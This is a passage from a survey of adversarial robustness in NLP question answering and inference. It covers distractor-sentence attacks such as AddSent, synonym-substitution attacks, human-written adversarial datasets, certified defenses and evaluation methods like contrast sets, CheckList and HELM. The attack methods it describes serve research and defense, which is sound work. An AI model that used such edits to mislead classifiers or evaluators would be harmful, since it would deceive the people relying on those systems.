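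Wang and Bansal also gave the model information about word relations, much as KIM does for NLI. For each word in the question or paragraph, two extra inputs indicate whether the other text contains a synonym or an antonym of it, according to WordNet. With ordinary training, these inputs raised F1 on AddSent only from 42.5% to 44.6%. With AddSentDiverse training, they raised F1 from 77.0% to 78.9% and brought the score on original paragraphs back to 84.5%. The model apparently could use the inputs only after training on examples in which an antonym mattered. Most of its remaining errors on AddSent, 88 of about 138, were on questions that it also got wrong without a distractor.

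This improves on the first attempt, but all four tests use sentences built by AddSent's rules. The model may have learned to recognize such sentences, and the experiment includes no distractors written in another way and no reworded questions. Defenses that never show the model a distractor have helped much less. Welbl and colleagues' training on altered questions raised F1 on AddSent by about 4 points. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) disturbs the model's word embeddings during training instead of adding sentences. This raised RoBERTa's F1 on AddSent and AddOneSent by about 5 points, and a refined version added about one more. RoBERTa had less room to improve than BiDAF because it started from a higher score. Even so, the gap between these gains and the 35-point gain in Jia and Liang's experiment suggests that much of what a model learns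 from one attack is specific to that attack.

### A small dose as a diagnosis

If retraining fixes a failure, that is also evidence about its cause. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a test. They took a model trained on an ordinary dataset and continued its training on a few examples, at most 1,000, from a challenge set (a test set built to probe one weakness). Then they measured it on both the ordinary test and the rest of the challenge set. They interpret the possible results as follows:

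- The model does well on both tests. The original training data lacked such examples, and the model could handle them once it had seen some.
- Neither score changes. The model itself has a weakness that a little exposure can't fix.
- The score on the ordinary test falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because their labels are distributed differently.

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" tests whether ESIM and Decomposable Attention improve on five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests after fine-tuning on a small number of examples from each test. After training on 100 examples containing an added tautology, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, ESIM recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost on the word-overlap and negation tests, and its accuracy on ordinary items stayed high. Neither model improved much on misspellings or long premises, although ESIM had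 lost only 2.5 points on long premises. A version of ESIM that also takes individual letters as input did no better on misspellings.

The number test shows why a quick recovery needs a closer look. ESIM made up its entire loss after 100 examples, but its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items fell substantially. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules label 82% of the 7,596 number items correctly:

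1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such items.
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 items.
3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 items.

None of the rules involves reading a number. A model that learned them would do well on the challenge set but badly on ordinary sentences containing "more than".

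The recovery on the tautology tests has a similar weakness, although Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a gap in the training data. The negation test adds the same phrase to every hypothesis in both the fine-tuning and test examples. When Naik and colleagues changed the phrase, their retrained model failed again. ESIM's recovery shows only that it can learn to ignore a fixed phrase, not irrelevant statements in general. A failure to recover is also limited evidence, because 1,000 examples may be too few. McCoy and colleagues used 30,000 to bring BERT to 100% on HANS.

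Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 examples with AddSent-style distractors recovered more than 60% of its lost performance, but its F1 on ordinary questions fell by 7%. QANet showed the same trend. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models again relied on the distractor always being at the end of the passage.

Later work found a similar drawback on another task, inference from tables. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned a large RoBERTa model on 100 to 300 altered examples. The model improved on altered test items whose label had changed, but got worse on the original test items.

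### Training and testing on AddSent

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report a much better outcome with a newer model. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million parameters, on a mix of about 80% SQuAD and 20% AddSent items. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 68.9% to 88.4% on AddSent and from 85.5% to 90.0% on SQuAD's development set. Adding a training term that rewards ranking the right answer above other names, dates or places of the same type brought the scores to 89.9% on AddSent and 90.7% on SQuAD. They conclude that a large enough model can become robust without losing accuracy on ordinary questions.

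Whether the gain means this depends on how AddSent was divided into training and test items, which the paper doesn't explain. AddSent's 3,560 items cover only 1,000 questions, most of them in several versions. The paper reports 1,779 training items, and the AddSent scores of all the retrained models are consistent with a test set of 1,780. So half of the items were probably used for training and the other half for testing.

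If they assigned items to the halves at random, most test questions also occurred in training. Take a question with four versions, one of which is in the test half. The chance that at least one of the other three is in the training half is about

$$1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$$

and that version has the same paragraph, question and correct answer. The model could then answer the test item from memory. Assigning whole questions to one half or the other would have prevented this, and the paper neither confirms nor rules out that the authors did so.

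The higher score on ordinary questions is also hard to explain. AddSent's questions make up nearly a tenth of SQuAD's development set. Even if training on AddSent had made the model answer all of them correctly, its score on the whole set would have risen by only about 1.4 points, but it rose by 4.5. The paper reports 10,570 SQuAD items in the training mix, the same number as in the development set. If they are the same items, the model was tested on questions it had trained on. The matching numbers may be a coincidence, and a smaller ELECTRA model's score on ordinary questions fell from 78.2% to 62.9% after similar training, which is evidence against an overlap.

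Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also didn't move the distractors or change the fake answers, so even with a clean split we couldn't tell whether ELECTRA had learned the same shortcuts as BiDAF. Adding 715 distractors of other kinds to the training data lowered ELECTRA's AddSent score from 88.4% to 86.1%. This could be because the model exploits AddSent's regularities or because it had fewer relevant examples to learn from. The 19.5-point gain shows that ELECTRA can fit AddSent, but not that it now checks whether a sentence answers the question.

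### Guaranteeing an answer for every permitted edit

Retraining on attacks is also limited because a stronger search may still find edits that work. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained models on edits from a fast attack, a slower and more thorough attack still fooled the models. Some researchers have therefore tried to produce certificates, which are proofs that no edit of a given kind can change a model's answer.

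A proof requires a precise list of what the attacker may do. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each word *xᵢ* of a text *x* a set *S*(*x*, *i*) of permitted words, which includes *xᵢ* itself. The attacker may choose one word from each set, so the permitted texts are

$$B(x) = \{\tilde x : \tilde x_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

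and their number is the product of the sizes of the sets. If every word has eight possible replacements, a text of *L* words has 9ᴸ versions. That is about 43 million for eight words and nearly 2 quadrillion for sixteen. The median IMDB film review in their experiments has 10³¹.

The sets are based on the eight nearest neighbors that the genetic attack considers. For testing, a language model also removes words that make the sentence too unlikely.

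Giving all neighboring words the same embedding would prevent swaps between them from affecting a model, but it would also make many words with different meanings indistinguishable. Each word's neighbors have neighbors of their own, and all of them would have to share one embedding. Jia and colleagues found that this would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

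### Interval bounds in a small network

Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each set of words with a range of numbers. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, and that "outdoors" has two permitted replacements:

| Word | *x₁* | *x₂* |
|---|---|---|
| outdoors | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| outside | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| alfresco | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Whichever word the attacker picks, *x₁* lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and *x₂* lies between 0.1 and 0.5. These two intervals form a box that contains all three words.

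Now take an invented layer with two units, which set negative results to zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; -x_1 + 2x_2)$$

The program finds a unit's highest possible value by using the upper end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the lower end where the weight is negative. It does the reverse to find the lowest possible value.

- *h₁* is at least 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7 and at most 2 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 1.9.
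- Before the cutoff at zero, *h₂* is at least −1.0 + 2 × 0.1 = −0.8 and at most −0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. After the cutoff, its interval runs from 0 to 0.4.

Suppose the model answers "entailment" whenever *h₁* − *h₂* is positive. The difference is at least 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so no permitted word can change the answer, and the program has proved this without trying each word. For a whole sentence, the program makes one box for each word and passes all the boxes through the network together, so the amount of work doesn't depend on the number of possible word combinations.

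The bound of 0.3 is well below the actual differences, which are 1.8 for "outdoors", 0.9 for "outside" and 1.1 for "alfresco". It comes from the corner of the box where *x₁* is 0.6 and *x₂* is 0.5, which matches none of the words. Such empty corners can make a proof fail. If we also permit "outdoor" with the embedding (1.0, 0.7), the box grows and the bound falls to 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The program can no longer certify the answer, although the difference for "outdoor" is 0.9 and the model would answer correctly with any of the four words.

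Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training the model to have narrow intervals. Their objective combines the ordinary loss *f* with the upper bound *u* on the loss that any permitted edit could cause:

$$(1-\kappa)\, f + \kappa\, u$$

where *κ* sets how much the worst case counts. Training starts with tiny boxes and gradually expands them to full size. The model also learns to transform the embeddings so that the permitted words fill their box better. Without that step, the certified share of film reviews never exceeded 52.2%.

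### Certified accuracy on SNLI

Robust accuracy is the share of test items on which the model is right for every permitted edit. Nobody can compute it directly for long texts, but it is at most the accuracy under an attack, which may miss an edit that works, and at least the certified accuracy, the share of items for which the model is proved to be right under every permitted edit. On SNLI, Jia and colleagues used the genetic attack, which could change only the hypothesis, on two models, Decomposable Attention and a bag-of-words model that adds up the word embeddings of each sentence and ignores their order.

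| SNLI | Accuracy under the genetic attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, ordinary training | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Bag of words, trained on random permitted edits | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Bag of words, trained with interval bounds | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| Decomposable Attention, ordinary training | 40.3 | 1.4 |
| Decomposable Attention, trained on random permitted edits | 70.8 | 1.4 |
| Decomposable Attention, trained with interval bounds | 73.7 | 72.4 |

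The ordinary bag-of-words model's robust accuracy is somewhere between 2.3% and 40.5%. Interval-bound training raises it to between 72.7% and 75.0%, a narrow range for such a large number of edits, but lowers accuracy on unaltered items from 83% to 79%.

Adding four randomly edited copies of each training example worked nearly as well against the attack as interval-bound training, with a gap of less than 3 points for Decomposable Attention. Hypotheses are short, so a few random edits may cover many of the edits an attacker could make. On film reviews, random edits raised accuracy under attack to only 35.2%, compared with 75.0% for interval-bound training.

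Certificates are also quick to compute, taking 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the genetic attack took over three hours. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same technique to swapped characters as well as synonyms.

The main obstacle is network depth, because the intervals tend to widen at every layer. The method therefore suits small networks, which start with lower accuracy. On unaltered SNLI items, the certified bag-of-words model scores 9 points lower than ESIM. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied interval bounds to BERT, the intervals were too wide to certify anything.

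### Voting over random edits

In 2020, Ye, Gong and Liu introduced SAFER, which avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It uses randomized smoothing: it makes many copies of the input, replaces words in each with random ones from their sets, and gives the answer the model chooses most often. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that this kind of certificate works with any model, including those that split words into smaller pieces.

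The proof relies on the overlap between sets of replacements. Suppose that "outdoors" and "outside" each have ten possible random replacements, eight of them shared. If an attacker swaps one for the other, 80% of the random copies still come from the shared words, so no answer's share of the votes can change by more than 20 points. If "entailment" had 90% of the votes, it keeps at least 70% and still wins. After *k* such swaps, its share is at least

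$$0.9 - (1 - 0.8^k)$$

which is 54% for two swaps and 41% for three, so the proof covers up to two. The program estimates the vote shares from a sample, which means the guarantee holds only with high probability, whereas an interval bound holds with certainty.

Smoothing can also reduce accuracy, because the model has to answer correctly from randomly edited text. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% while its robustness improved somewhat. The paper, which proposes a competing method, attributes the drop to random replacements that connect many unrelated words.

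### Limiting how strongly the output reacts

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit the model's sensitivity instead of tracing boxes through it. A growth bound matrix *M* has an entry for each pair of an output *i* and an input number *j*. The entry is a ceiling on how steeply that output *Fᵢ* can rise or fall as that input changes. If an edit changes the inputs by *δ*, the output can then change by at most

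$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

In the small network above, the ceilings for *h₁* are 2 and 1, the sizes of its two weights. Swapping "outdoors" for "outside" changes the inputs by −0.2 and 0.3, so *h₁* can change by at most 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. It falls by exactly that much, from 1.8 to 1.1.

During training, the method adds the sum of all entries of *M* to the loss, so the model learns to react less to any small change, even one that doesn't correspond to a permitted word. This is faster than interval-bound training. One recurrent network took 25 seconds per pass over the data instead of almost five minutes. The method also seems to reduce accuracy less. On film reviews, a convolutional network scored 90.2% on unaltered text with this method and 81.7% with interval bounds. Under the genetic attack, the scores were 76.6% and 76.0%.

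These figures are not certified, though. The paper claims 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on film reviews, 16.7 points above interval bounds, but both numbers match its results for the recurrent network under one attack. The same network scored 76.8% under another, and no table gives the share of items whose predictions were proven robust. For recurrent networks, Bouri and Saoud also compute the matrix only for the last step in each reading direction, which doesn't by itself bound the effect of changing a word earlier in the text. The method is therefore better described as a promising defense against known attacks. They tested it on film reviews and on sorting questions by topic, but not on NLI or question answering.

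### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the edits on its list, and an attacker can use others. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison on film reviews, a BERT model with SAFER scored 93.5% on unaltered text but 9.5% under TextFooler, slightly below the 10.3% that an undefended BERT scored. They note that most certified defenses assume access to the attacker's set of synonyms. TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbors per word, so it can probably use many words that aren't in SAFER's sets.

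The methods of Jia and colleagues and of Bouri and Saoud also cover only replacements. Jia and colleagues leave inserted and deleted words to future work, so their guarantee doesn't cover adding "and true is true" to a hypothesis or a distractor to a SQuAD paragraph. The SNLI certificates don't cover changes to the premise either.

For NLI, the most serious gap in a robustness proof is that it doesn't establish whether the listed edits preserve the label. Jia and colleagues rely on earlier human checks of the genetic attack's replacements, but Chiang and Lee later found that few such replacements are synonyms. If "Malaysia" is a permitted replacement for "Singapore", the proof guarantees overstability, because a certified model will still answer "entailment" when the hypothesis places the tourist in the wrong country.

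Jia and colleagues call robustness of this kind necessary but not sufficient for understanding language. It is necessary only if every permitted edit leaves the right answer unchanged, which the proof assumes. Enlarging the sets of permitted words to stop more attacks would add more edits that should change the answer. Removing doubtful words would make the certificate more meaningful but leave more words for an attacker to use. A detector for altered text avoids this conflict because it can flag an edit without determining the new label, but it offers no guarantee and doesn't improve the model's understanding.

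## How did these attacks change the way language models are tested?

A defense covers only the edits its designers had in mind, so researchers have to test a model on other edits to learn how well it handles them. *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts's slides for a Stanford course, compares two ways of testing. In a standard evaluation, researchers create one dataset, split it into a training set and a test set, and measure the system on the test set after development. In an adversarial evaluation, they build the system on whatever data they like and then write new test examples that they know or suspect will be hard for it. In both cases, they report the score as an estimate of how well the system generalizes.

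The second procedure can be unfair if the training data never showed the system what the new test requires. Potts illustrates this by asking what number comes after 3, 3, 5, 4. One answer is 4, because the sequence lists the number of letters in "one", "two", "three", "four" and "five", but other rules also fit the first four numbers. Someone who answers differently may have seen too few numbers to find the intended rule.

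### Questions that the paragraph doesn't answer

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which includes training data as well as a new test. Jia and Liang had earlier created AddSent, and the three researchers attribute its success partly to SQuAD's guarantee that every question has an answer in the paragraph. SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, 43,498 of them in the training set.

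Crowdworkers saw a paragraph with its existing questions and wrote up to five new ones that could not be answered from it. Each new question had to concern something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. Without these conditions, a model could recognize unanswerable questions by their unrelated wording or because the paragraph lacked the type of answer requested, such as a company name. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

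These workers wrote new questions that the paragraph almost answers, whereas AddSent keeps the original question and adds a near-answer to the paragraph. In a sample of 100 new questions, 20 relied on an antonym and 21 on a changed name, number or date, the same changes AddSent makes. The others were more varied. For example, given a paragraph naming *Y. pestis* as the cause of the Black Death, one worker asked who discovered the bacterium. Seven of the 100 questions could be answered from the paragraph, although they were meant to be unanswerable.

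The variety made the task much harder. Rajpurkar and colleagues also used AddSent's rules to generate unanswerable questions automatically, then trained and tested three models with these questions and with the ones people wrote. The best F1 score was 89.6% with the automatic questions and 67.6% with the human-written ones. On the hidden test set, the best model scored 66.3%, people scored 89.5%, and a program that never answered would have scored 48.9%. Later models overtook the human score.

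### Does this training help against distractors?

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, fine-tuned three pretrained models on either the original SQuAD or SQuAD 2.0. One of the models was SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained to predict runs of words. The researchers then added one distractor to each paragraph, much as AddOneSent does, and asked only answerable questions.

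| F1 (%) before → after adding a distractor | Trained on the original SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 and forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

The extra training on SQuAD 2.0 seems at first to hurt the models, but it also changed the kind of mistake they made. The distractor changed RoBERTa's right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of questions after ordinary training, but on only 8.0% after training on SQuAD 2.0. On another 20.5%, the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 changed its right answer to "unanswerable". It apparently detected that the distractor didn't answer the question, but it didn't give the answer from the sentence that did.

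When Tran and colleagues removed the option to decline to answer, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did 5 to 7 points better under attack than those trained on the original SQuAD. They also did better on four of five other question answering datasets with added distractors. However, developers can use this gain only when they know every question has an answer, and SQuAD 2.0 was meant for cases where that isn't known in advance.

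Training on SQuAD 2.0 also created a new weakness. Tran and colleagues turned a question into a statement, put "not" before its adjective and added the result to the paragraph. For a question about which choice is "typically left independent", they added that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, and in 38% to 45% of all cases the model went from a right answer to "unanswerable". Tran and colleagues suspect that the models find the sentence most like the question and output "unanswerable" if the two conflict. That would often work in SQuAD 2.0, because many of its unanswerable questions conflict with a similar sentence in the paragraph.

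### Writing a test while the model answers

The SQuAD 2.0 workers wrote their questions without seeing how a model would respond. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave online workers a live model to fool. They cite both Glockner's one-word replacements and Jia and Liang's distractors as evidence that models exploit biases in their data. If people can find such biases, they reason, the resulting examples can go into the training data until the bias is gone. Each round works like this:

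1. A writer receives a premise of several sentences and a label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label but should fool the model.
2. The model answers at once and shows its probability for each label. If it is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. If the model is wrong, two other people label the pair. If they disagree, a third decides. A pair with no agreement is thrown out, and the checkers can also overrule the writer's label.
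4. The researchers train a stronger model on all the examples, including those that failed to fool the old one. The test set contains only checked examples that did fool it. The next round starts with the new model.

In one example, the premise is that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat," contradicts the premise, but it reuses so many of the premise's words that the model labeled the pair "entailment".

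| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that the writers faced | BERT | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts that fooled the model and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries per premise | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

A better model should be harder to fool, so the share of successful attempts is a measure of the model's quality. But the share also depends on the kind of text used. It rose slightly in the third round, despite the stronger model, because that round added news, fiction, speeches and other kinds of text. On Wikipedia premises alone, it fell to 6.9%.

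The test sets were very hard for models. The table shows accuracy after training on SNLI, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset and all three rounds. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

In the last row, RoBERTa gained at most 3 points from reading the premise in rounds 2 and 3, so it could achieve most of its improvement over guessing from the hypothesis alone. Nie and colleagues conclude that the pairs are too difficult for current models. That may be true, but the figures also show that writing pairs to fool a model didn't remove annotation artifacts.

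The new training data helped with some of the older edits. On Naik and colleagues' stress tests, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numbers and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms in familiar genres. Nie and colleagues report that it also helped on negation and word overlap, but RoBERTa's scores on those tests changed by less than one point.

### The same loop for reading comprehension

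*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a similar loop with SQuAD's format. It too cites Jia and Liang on the blind spots that a dataset's design can leave in a model. A worker writes a question about a paragraph, marks the answer and sees what the model marks. If the F1 between the two answers is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try again. The threshold is low so that a worker can't win just because the two answers differ slightly. For example, if the worker marks "New York" and the model marks "New York City", F1 is 80% and the model wins.

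They ran the loop separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions against each model, including 10,000 for training. Three other people then tried to answer each question in the development and test sets. A question stayed only if at least one of them gave the same answer as its writer.

| Model that the writers faced | Questions that beat the model (%) | Questions that others could answer (%) | Human F1 on the remaining test questions (%) |
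|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4 | 88.0 | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0 | 82.6 | 73.7 |

Against stronger models, writers also produced questions that were harder for people, who had scored 91.2% on SQuAD, so some of a model's low score on these sets must come from questions that are difficult or unclear for anyone. But writers also moved away from questions that models could answer by keyword matching, the weakness AddSent had exposed. They were told to avoid words from the paragraph, and the longest run of words shared by a question and its paragraph fell from an average of 3.0 in SQuAD to 2.0 in the questions written against RoBERTa.

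*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo, Jia and colleagues, 2021) moved this kind of testing to a public website. It opened with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Visitors write examples to fool a current model and can explain why they think it failed, and other people check the examples. The NLI task continues from the three rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, and the first question answering round uses the *Beat the AI* data. Kiela and colleagues want continuing rounds to replace fixed tests, which models now master within a year or two of publication.

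### Is such a test tied to one model?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue against tests built to be adversarial, which they say guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities a test should measure.

The filter could cause this because it keeps only the items the live model gets wrong, so the test can leave out important items and include rare ones. Suppose that two models each fail on 10% of ordinary items, but on different ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally accurate. AdvGLUE has the same problem, since its automatically generated examples all fooled BERT and RoBERTa.

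The scores in *Adversarial NLI* show this effect. The RoBERTa models that writers tried to fool in round 2 scored 19.3% on that round's test, while a BERT model trained on nearly the same data scored 32.6%. In round 3 the figures were 20.4% and 33.4%. Yet RoBERTa did better than BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI, and was well ahead on round 1. The round 2 and 3 tests ranked the stronger model below the weaker one mainly because writers had written the examples to fool the stronger one.

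Nie and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They write that their method doesn't depend on any particular model and that researchers could put a more varied group of models in the loop. Kiela and colleagues, whose paper came out in the same month as Bowman and Dahl's, did this in a fourth NLI round, using two models with different designs so that the examples wouldn't fit either one too closely. They also defend the focus on failures, arguing that a system in a critical role has to handle the worst case as well as the average one.

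*Beat the AI* offers some evidence that what writers find extends beyond the model they write against. Bartolo and colleagues tested RoBERTa on questions it couldn't answer when trained on SQuAD. It scored 41.0% F1 after training on questions written against RoBERTa, and 39.9% after training on questions written against the much weaker BiDAF. Training on questions written against an old model evidently still helps a new one. This supports using such questions as training data more than it supports using them to rank models, which is where the objection applies. Writing questions against a more varied group of models only partly solves that problem, because the test still leaves out whatever all of them can do.

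### Groups of near-identical items

Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They asked experts, usually the people who had made a dataset, to change some of its test items slightly, in most cases so that the right answer changed. The method resembles Glockner and colleagues' replacements, but the experts could change more than one word and choose whichever edits mattered for the task. Contrast sets do not depend on a model, because the experts did not select edits for fooling one.

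Because the items belong together, a contrast set also allows a stricter score. Consistency is the share of groups in which the model gets every item right:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{groups with every answer right}}{\text{all groups}}$$

Take an invented group of four hypotheses for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field".

| Hypothesis | Right label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
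| There are animals outdoors. (original) | entailment | entailment |
| There are animals indoors. | contradiction | entailment |
| There are puppies outdoors. | neutral | neutral |
| There are no animals outdoors. | contradiction | contradiction |

The model's accuracy on the group is 75%, but the group doesn't count toward its consistency. If the model gets all four items right in a second group, its accuracy over both groups is 87.5% and its consistency is 50%. Consistency is the stricter score, and it is useful because a model gets no credit for the "outdoors" item if it treats "indoors" the same way.

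Consistency also falls when errors have nothing to do with the edits. A model that is right on 90% of items, with its errors spread at random, would get all four items in a group right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. For that model, a consistency score of 66% would not indicate a special weakness near the original items, so it makes sense to report accuracy and consistency together.

### Revising the training data

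Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used the same kind of edit mainly for training, in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowdworkers to revise film reviews and SNLI pairs just enough to change the label. For NLI, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis.

Suppose the premise "A man is crossing a field" is paired with the hypothesis "Nobody is in the field", which contradicts it. A worker could change the premise to "The field is empty", which entails the hypothesis. The word "nobody" then occurs once with the contradiction label and once with the entailment label, so it no longer helps a model guess which one applies.

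Models trained only on the original items did badly on the revised ones, and models trained only on the revised items did badly on the originals. Models trained on both sets did well on both. This fits the explanation that models learn whatever clues their data contains. The combined data could still contain clues, because the revisers may have had habits of their own, such as a preference for inserting "not".

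### Tests in the manner of software engineers

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and two colleagues had earlier searched for rewriting rules that change a model's answers. In 2020 the three, joined by Tongshuang Wu, turned the idea around in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a testing method called CheckList. The tester first lists skills that a model ought to have, such as handling negation or names, and then writes tests for each, as programmers do for each part of a program. There are three types of test, illustrated here with invented examples:

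- A minimum functionality test uses very simple items that require one skill. For comparisons, the premise might be "Ana is taller than Ben" and the hypothesis "Ben is taller than Ana". The model should answer "contradiction".
- An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the answer. If "Maria" replaces "Ana" in both sentences, the model should still answer "contradiction".
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should push the answer one way. If "The soup was cold" is added to a restaurant review, the model's probability for "positive" should not rise.

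Like the synonym attacks, CheckList's invariance test uses edits that should preserve the label, and the TextAttack library includes an attack based on CheckList. But a CheckList tester chooses the edit before seeing the model's response, so the edit is less likely to succeed by changing the right answer. Directional tests require even less certainty about labels. A tester who adds a complaint about the soup to a restaurant review only needs to know that the complaint doesn't make the review more positive, not whether the review is still positive overall.

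### Robustness as a regular part of a model's score

Attack papers usually tested a few models once. Two projects tried to give every model on a leaderboard a robustness score. In *Dynaboard* (2021), Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, again including Jia, extended the Dynabench site so that researchers submit the model itself instead of its answers. The site can then measure properties that leaderboards had usually left out, including memory use, speed and robustness.

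A year later, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a common set of tests for many language models. Robustness is one of its seven measures, alongside others such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A program makes small changes to each test item, for example to its spelling or capitalization, and the robustness score uses the model's worst result across the versions of that item, as Jia and Liang's scoring of AddSent did. HELM doesn't search for edits that hurt a particular model, so its scores are easier to compare across models but less informative about how a model would perform against a determined attacker. For two of its datasets, HELM also uses Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets to check whether models change their answers when they should.

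In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) wrote tests for each level of language, from letters and word forms to sentence structure, meaning and dialect. One test changes "They were afraid of the robots" to "They were fearless of the robots", and another changes "Bob sued Bill" to "Bill sued Bob". The researchers cite Jia and Liang among the work that showed how poorly models handle altered input. They object that CheckList requires developers to invent their own tests and that its templates produce edits with little variety.

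In FLUKE, the language model GPT-4o writes the edits, and a program discards any that change too much of the text. For the four classification tasks, paid annotators then check whether each edit is of the right kind and still reads well. Most tests keep 70% to 90% of their items at this first stage. Annotators then label each edited item without seeing its old label, and items they can't decide on are dropped. This leaves about 100 items per test for each task. For the two tasks where models write text, which are following instructions and solving math problems, the authors checked the items themselves and skipped the first stage.

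Asking people for the label after the edit deals with the main flaw of the synonym attacks, and it lets FLUKE mix label-preserving and label-changing edits in one score. If *oᵢ* is 1 when the model gets the original item right and 0 otherwise, and *mᵢ* is the same for the edited item, the score over *N* items is

$$U = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

and lower is better. Suppose that a model gets 80 of 100 original items right. After the edit, it gets 8 of those wrong and 5 others newly right. Its accuracy falls by only 3 points, to 77%, but *U* is 13. Otmakhova and colleagues count the 5 improvements as failures too, because a model that understood the text would not need a particular wording to get it right.

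This is reasonable for edits that keep the meaning. An edit that changes the task, such as adding a negation, may make the item easier or harder, and *U* doesn't separate that effect from brittleness. A model whose answers vary from run to run would also score above zero on unedited text, so a second run on the originals would be a useful baseline.

### Letting a model write the contrast set

Expert-written contrast sets are slow to make. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, gives an average of three minutes per item for one of Gardner and colleagues' sets. At that rate, 3,000 items would take 150 hours. Lin gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 500 SNLI test items of each label and asked it to change each hypothesis minimally, once for each of the other two labels. It wrote the resulting 3,000 items in 90 minutes.

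ELECTRA-small scored 89.0% on SNLI's test set and 83.2% on the new items. The drop is smaller than those in the early attack papers, perhaps partly because the instruction for turning entailments into contradictions required an obvious contradiction. Wrong labels may account for part of the drop. Lin read only a tenth of the items, but found no serious problem in that sample.

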